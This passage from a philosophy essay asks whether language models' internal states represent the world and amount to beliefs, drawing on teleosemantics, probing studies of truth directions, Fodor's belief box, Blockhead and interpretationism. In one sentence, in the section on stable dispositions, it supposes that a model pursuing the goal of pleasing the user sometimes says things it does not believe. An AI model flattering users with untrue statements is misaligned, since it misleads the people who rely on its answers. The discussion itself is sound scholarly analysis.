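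Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar case in which an engineer sets a network's weights at random and they happen to match those of a fully trained language model. They accept that this network would represent nothing, though even a short period of training would begin to give its states functions. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different because its weights come from the original's training. In their second case, two models have identical weights, one after full training and the other, by coincidence, after learning only to predict text. Some states would then represent the world in the first model but not in the second, although both would answer every question the same way. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject teleosemantics for people too.

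### What does training select for?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like natural selection for teleosemantics to apply. Changes to the weights that reduce error persist, much as traits that help survival do. Mutations are random and changes to the weights are not, but they see no reason why that should matter. The content of a model's states then depends on what counts as an error. When a model learns to predict text, its error on each token is

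−log P(next token | preceding tokens).

If the text continues with "Warsaw", a model that gave this word a probability of 0.5 has an error of about 0.69, and one that gave it 0.9 has an error of about 0.11. The error would be the same if Warsaw were not the capital of Poland, because the formula uses only the probability the model gave to the word that appears in the text.

Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that language models perform only linguistic tasks and so cannot represent the concrete objects and properties that language describes. He was more hopeful about chatbots, because they may have tasks that concern the world, such as helping someone book a flight.

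Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively argue that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough to make a model's states about the world. There are far more possible descriptions than situations. A network could memorise many descriptions separately, but it can usually predict more with fewer resources by identifying which situation the text describes. Training therefore favours states that track situations. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose states track the board because doing so helps the model predict moves. They expect such cases only in limited domains, since most text does not follow strict rules as game records do.

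The argument is strong for Othello, where the board and the rules determine which moves are legal. It is weaker for text about cats or capitals, because what people write depends directly on what they believe and only indirectly on the facts. If most writers share a misconception, a model that predicts the misconception has a smaller error than one that predicts the truth. Training on prediction may thus select for states that track what people think about the world. Those states would track more than patterns of words, but they would not necessarily be about the cats or capitals themselves.

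Most chatbots undergo further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. Developers often ask these people to prefer answers that are helpful, harmless and honest, which includes being accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on this stage, which they call preference tuning. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is. If a state survives this training because it carries information that helps the model give accurate answers, carrying that information becomes its function. The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) therefore requires a grounded state to have both a suitable causal or informational relation to the world and a history of selection for carrying that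 information. A model's states can meet both conditions even if the model makes many mistakes.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that preference tuning is a fairly marginal procedure. Models are already impressive before tuning, so it would be odd if tuning gave them content they had lacked. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since simple animals have states with content and a complicated system might produce impressive output without any.

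That answers Grindrod, but two difficulties remain. The first is that people reward answers they believe to be accurate. If the people comparing answers share a false belief, training will favour the false answer, so one could say that it selects for agreement with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that when people check their sources, what they reward depends on the facts, as a frog's meals depended on nutrition. Some training avoids the difficulty by having a program check the answers, for example by testing whether code runs correctly. But success there depends on facts about code, which tells us little about K.

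The second difficulty is that a state can survive training without having been selected. A model may have learned the capital of Poland by predicting text, and preference tuning may have included no examples relevant to it. The state that stores this fact then persists because nothing changed it, as a harmless trait may persist in an animal. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to domains in which the training emphasised accuracy. Even in those domains, it seems safer to attribute the new function to general mechanisms for producing accurate answers than to each state that stores a fact.

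In a later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts. A model might track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but that we have no words for. If so, neither "cat" nor "talk of cats" would be quite the right description of K's content.

### Cameras and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict how the recordings continue. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feeling of a kick. Like a language model, though, it would only be predicting the next item in a record that people had produced, so it would need something more for its states to be about footballs.

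Existing systems differ in the same way. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and its training rewards tracking the world only as far as the matching requires. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore doubt that its states are grounded. SayCan combines a language model with a robot. If someone asks for help with a spilled drink, the language model divides the job into steps and another component controls the movements. But the outcome of the movements never changes the language model, so the robot adds nothing to the content of the model's states. RT-2 is a better candidate for grounding, because its training adjusts the network itself to turn images and instructions into actions that achieve a goal.

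The table applies the main theories to each kind of system. The first row is a reconstruction, since Fodor did not discuss such systems.

| Theory | Text-only model | Model with image input | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric dependence | "talk of cats", or no definite content | "cat" is possible, but image patterns compete with it, as in people | the same, if its sensors affect the state in question |
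| Teleosemantics | about the world if training rewarded accuracy; doubtful from prediction alone, except in limited domains | depends on the training, not on the images | about the world if success in action shaped the states |
| Structural correspondence | about the world if a match with it explains success | the same condition | the same condition, easier to meet in tasks such as navigation |
| Inherited reference (output words only) | words can refer | words can refer | words can refer |

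### Can a text-bound model exploit the structure of the world?

Williams examines the condition in the third row for models whose only contact with the world is through text. Whether a system exploits a match with the world depends on what counts as success, which depends on the system's task. A language model that completes "The capital of Poland is" could be stating a fact or predicting a likely word, and the same answer is usually right for both.

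Williams distinguishes predicting text from stating facts by supposing that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would get the fact wrong but correctly predict what people write. Following Shea, Williams takes the model's training to determine its task. The answer is a success if the model learned only to predict text, but a failure if human feedback also trained it to give true answers.

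However, the task does not determine which correspondence the model uses. A model that only predicts text might use the facts to do so. For example, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the real capitals and then introduce errors. Another model might use only statistics about which names occur together. Preference tuning further encourages a model to develop states that match the facts, but it does not guarantee them.

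Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would adjust the arrangement of a model's activations to match either the real relations between countries and capitals or the statistics of how their names occur together. They would then see which adjustment improved the model's performance more. The experiment requires cases where the relations and the statistics differ. For example, people may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja.

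Yida Chen and colleagues carried out part of such an experiment in 2023 with two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude from the model's activation for its name. They then moved the activation towards or away from the values that the probe associated with the city's true position, and asked the model which country the city was in. Moving it away made the answers much worse, while moving it closer improved them only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

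This is evidence that the models' answers depended on states that match real geography. Williams notes that both models had learned only to predict text, so on his account the researchers should have measured whether the edits made the models better at predicting likely words, not whether the answers were true. He also notes that the researchers did not test the rival explanation, that the models exploit a match between their states and how people use place names. An experiment on a chatbot trained for accuracy could address both points if it included pairs of cities that are close together but that people seldom mention together.

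## Does having a world model amount to having beliefs?

Suppose an experiment showed that a chatbot's answers depend on internal states that match where cities are. The chatbot would have a world model in the working sense, and on some theories its states would be about the cities, but it still might not believe anything about them. On Fodor's view, a belief is an inner representation that plays a particular role, and the same representation can instead play the role of a hope or a supposition.

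### The belief box

Fodor's boxes stand for these roles. The inner sentence "there is juice in the refrigerator" is in Mary's belief box if she believes it, and in her desire box if she only wants it to be true. If she is thirsty, the belief might send her to the refrigerator and the desire to the shop. Dennett quotes a passage from *Psychosemantics* in which Fodor says that a state counts as a belief because of how it is connected to perception, behaviour and the rest of the mind. Fodor denied that these connections also determine the belief's content. A world model might have definite content and still lack the connections that make a state a belief.

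Fodor said little about which connections put a sentence in the belief box, as Pautz points out in *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire*. Fodor and Lepore once tentatively suggested that states are beliefs if they interact with desires to cause behaviour as some decision theory describes. Pautz's example is a chimpanzee that pokes a stick into a hole to get termites. One inner state represents that the stick will bring out termites, another represents getting termites, and together they cause an action that will satisfy the second if the first is true.

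A language model can write one speech arguing that the Earth is flat and another arguing that it is round. The model presumably represents the claim each speech defends, so representing a claim cannot be enough for believing it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about detecting single concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when a system represents a complete proposition, it could be aiming at it, believing it, or supposing it for the sake of argument.

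A debater can argue both sides of a question while holding the same belief, and that belief affects how they argue each side. A language model could have something similar that plays the role of the belief box. Suppose a model has a state that marks Warsaw as the capital of Poland. The model uses this state to answer "Warsaw" when a user wants the truth, and to avoid "Warsaw" when a user asks for a lie. If researchers changed the state to mark Kraków instead, the model should answer "Kraków" when the user wants the truth, and "Warsaw" should become an acceptable lie. The change should hardly affect a story the model writes about a Poland whose capital is Gdańsk. But if the model had a separate store of answers for each kind of request, no single state would be a good candidate for its belief.

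The state would not have to be active all the time. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which people keep while they are asleep, from judgements active at a given moment. A network would store dispositional beliefs in its weights and have judgements in its activations.

### Stable dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have representations with causal powers and some capacity for folk reasoning, but their second test for belief concerns action. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined belief and desire in terms of each other. On his definition, desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. A system without desires therefore has no beliefs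 on this definition.

One doubt is whether producing text counts as acting. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some language models control robots, and that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also discuss games such as the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT play both roles. The older version tended to make higher offers as the proposer after it had played the responder. The newer version asked for less as the responder if it had already been the proposer.

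Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that the models can use game theory to deal with other agents, which seems too generous. A purely selfish proposer should offer the least that the other player will accept, whether or not it has played the other role. The models may have learned something about what the other player wants, but the earlier rounds may also just have shifted the numbers they produced. In that case, the result would show only that the preceding text affects their behaviour.

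Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a large task into parts, write and test code over many steps, and change their approach when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the fault is in a certain file and intends to fix it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications:

- The agent's goals come from a user's instructions.
- Each session starts without any memory of earlier ones.
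- Training, hidden instructions and the user's requests all shape what the agent does, and they may not add up to a coherent set of goals.

The first complication is not very serious, since employees also get many of their goals from other people. The second no longer applies to every system, because some save notes and read them later. The third is harder to dismiss. It is related to instability, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means.

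Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and a model that contradicts itself sometimes says things it does not believe. The second reply needs independent support, because almost any answer might please someone. They call the evidence inconclusive and recommend testing whether a model's strategies in games survive changes to the prompt. They expect the question to be easier for a representationalist such as Fodor, since researchers have complete access to a model's internal states.

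### Looking for a mark of truth

Economists can measure people's beliefs by offering bets. Someone who prefers a dollar if it rains to a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. But a language model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks claims as true or false. They give four conditions for such a state to be belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

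- **Accuracy:** it marks most claims correctly on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** its marks are roughly consistent, including across rewordings and combinations of sentences with "not" and "and".
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in a way appropriate to belief, to work out what to write.

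Use is the condition closest to the belief box. For example, if researchers edited a model to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model used that mark, it might start advising people to take a newspaper out in the rain. Accuracy is further from Fodor's theory, which allows someone to have mostly false beliefs about dogs. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs would help explain why language models are so successful. They accept that uniformity is a practical requirement, since a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that researchers could not easily read.

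Early probes for truth looked accurate but failed on coherence. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of them negated. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences.

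A model of activations that Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 shows how this can happen. Let τ be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where t_G and t_P are two directions in activation space.

| Sentence | True? | Sign along t_G | Sign along t_P |
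|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | + | + |
| Paris is in Australia | no | − | − |
| Paris is not in France | no | − | + |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | + | − |

The two directions classify every affirmative sentence the same way, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences could learn either one. If it learns t_P, it misclassifies every negated sentence. In these examples, t_P tracks whether the city is correctly paired with the country, regardless of whether the sentence is negated.

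Later studies found that the failure depends on the model and on where researchers look. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics for the seven-billion-weight Llama-2 but succeeded on all six for the seventy-billion-weight version of Llama-3.1 trained to follow instructions. However, Bao and colleagues counted any result better than chance as a success.

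In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared probes across the layers of a Llama-3.1 model with eight billion parameters. From the fourth layer to the tenth, a probe trained on simple affirmative facts misclassified almost all negated sentences, but in the middle layers it classified them well. The model seems to represent the association between Paris and France, for example, before it represents whether a whole sentence about them is true. The probes did much worse on sentences that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the directions that the probes found. This makes it harder to maintain that the probes reveal a standing belief, though all the models in the study were small.

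*Social Priors* (2026) reports that a single direction in Qwen3-32B, a larger model, perfectly separated true from false sentences, both affirmative and negated. The probe was trained on negated sentences, so this result does not show whether it could generalise to them without such training. On 200 other statements, it ranked a true one above a false one between 94 and 100 per cent of the time across 15 versions of the model. But when the threshold let through only 1 per cent of false statements, it typically identified just half of the true ones.

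Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions. Large models did well on accuracy. Changing activations along the directions found by probes reliably changed the models' behaviour, which supports the claim that the models use the information the probes detect. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects, but the models were only moderately coherent. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard accounts of belief. Moderate coherence is not a strong reason to disagree, since people's beliefs are not fully consistent either.

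It is harder to show that the mark represents truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can train probes only on settled facts, which are usually also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners. A state that tracked what most people believe could pass many of the same tests. To distinguish such a state from one that tracks truth, researchers would need cases where the model has good evidence that a popular belief is false. They would also have to check that the state guides the model's advice as well as its answers to questions about truth.

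### The case for judging by behaviour

Interpretationists think this search is unnecessary. On their view, a system has beliefs if attributing them best explains its behaviour, and no further fact about its internal workings could show that the attribution was wrong. Dennett uses a frog to illustrate his disagreement with Fodor. Fodor's realism seems to allow that the frog could believe one thing even if everything about how it lives supported attributing a different belief to it. Dennett denies that this is possible, because he thinks there is no further fact that could make the attribution wrong.

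A thought experiment by Pautz supports Dennett here. An ancestor of ours without language gets cheese for pressing a button when two chips differ in colour and a shock for pressing it when they match. Shown a red chip and a green one, the ancestor presses. On Fodor's theory, this happens because the belief box contains "the colours are different" and "if I press when they are different, I get cheese". In one trial, a malfunction replaces these with "the colours are the same" and "if I press when they are the same, I get cheese". The two errors cancel out, so the ancestor's experiences and dispositions to act do not change. The theory seems to imply that the ancestor now believes red and green look the same, which Pautz thinks is plainly wrong. Fodor could tighten the conditions for entering the belief box, but Pautz argues that this is no better, because the ancestor would then lose the original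 belief without any change in experience or dispositions.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply a behavioural approach to chatbots in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever argue directly from language models' ability to answer questions and make suggestions to the conclusion that they have beliefs and desires, without starting from a theory of belief. The argument could be filled in as follows. Answering a question, rather than merely making sounds after it, requires drawing on what one takes to be true. Suggesting a hotel near the station requires treating some outcomes as better than others. If chatbots really do these things, they have the states required to do them. People successfully attributed beliefs to one another for thousands of years without knowing anything about neurons, and a surprising discovery about the brain would not show that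 nobody had ever believed anything.

An interpreter can treat the opposing speeches about the Earth as ways of doing what the user asked, so they are not a serious problem for this view. But this flexibility is also a problem because, as Wilder observes in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, any behaviour makes sense if one attributes sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. Wilder's solution is to judge a system against what a rational agent ought to believe in its circumstances. This requires a standard of rationality, which people do not fully meet either.

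### Two systems that behave alike

Fodor's side can reply with a case Ned Block described in 1981. A machine, now known as "Blockhead", holds an intelligent conversation by looking up the user's words in a giant database of all possible exchanges and printing the reply stored there. A second machine gives the same replies by working them out from representations of what the conversation is about. If behaviour were all that mattered, both machines would have the same beliefs, but most people think Blockhead has none.

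Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not Blockheads, because they produce text that is not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Blockhead would also be impossible to build, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of a hundred words, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In practice, a machine that converses well about new topics must have some efficient way of working out its replies, so its behaviour is good evidence of how it works inside. Block's case shows only that having good evidence for belief does not amount to having a belief.

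The cases of Blockhead and Pautz's ancestor are compatible, though they seem to support opposite conclusions. Blockhead's inner processes are organised quite differently from a thinker's, while in the ancestor the organisation stays the same and only the symbols change. One can therefore hold that belief requires the right inner organisation, and that this organisation also determines what the belief is about. Dennett has long held that content depends on function, a view Fodor rejected. A Fodorian who accepts the verdict on Blockhead still has to explain why swapping two symbols should change what someone believes when it changes nothing else.

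### Attitudes without minds

Chalmers proposes a way to study machines without settling this dispute. In the 1970s, David Lewis asked how we could work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about that person, while Donald Davidson allowed only evidence from behaviour. Chalmers's "propositional interpretability" applies Lewis's version of the problem to AI. Its long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes, such as what it treats as true, what probabilities it assigns, and what its goals are.

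Chalmers allows for "generalised" attitudes, which need not be beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. They include map-like representations and do not require a mind. A thermostat, for example, may represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. Researchers could ask which of a language model's states work like models of the world and which work like goals, without deciding whether it believes or wants anything. They could also invent more precise categories if the everyday ones fit badly.

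This makes the research easier to start, but researchers still have to decide what would count as a goal or a model. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common method, in which researchers check whether a candidate inner state performs the functions characteristic of a belief, a desire or an intention. Some of those functions involve what the system does, so even researchers who study its inner states need evidence about behaviour.

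Goals may also matter to whether a system can be harmed. Goldstein and Levinstein note that one important account of harm appeals to the satisfaction of desires, though they add that more may be necessary, such as consciousness. They do not claim that any current model has moral standing. If harm depends on desires, a world model alone does not make a system capable of being harmed, because a system could represent its surroundings accurately without wanting anything, as Othello-GPT seems to do with its board. Finding goals in Chalmers's generalised sense would not show that a system can be harmed either, since thermostats also have goals in that sense.

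### Is the inside the wrong place to look?

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) objects to looking for meaning and agency inside language models at all. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that meaning and correctness depend on shared practices, or "language games", and that inner representations alone cannot guarantee them. On Robert Brandom's account, asserting something also means taking on a commitment that others can challenge and demand reasons for. If an engineer says that a bridge is safe and it collapses, people can hold the engineer to account, but when a chatbot says so, it is people who decide whether to rely on the statement and people who answer for the consequences.

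Fenoglio concludes that attributing properties of the human side of the exchange to the machine is a category mistake. Neither a more capable model nor any test of behaviour could change this, because taking part in such a practice is a status that people confer, not an ability. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could confer that status on machines.

This account fits assertion better than belief. The chimpanzee with the stick seems to believe that it will get termites, though nobody asks it for reasons, and Fodor applied his theory to animals without language to cover cases like this. A Wittgensteinian could reply that even the possibility of error depends on a practice. If Othello-GPT represents e5 wrongly and predicts an illegal move, the move is illegal only because people play by those rules. But a chimpanzee that pokes its stick into an empty hole has made a mistake whether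 or not anyone is there to correct it.
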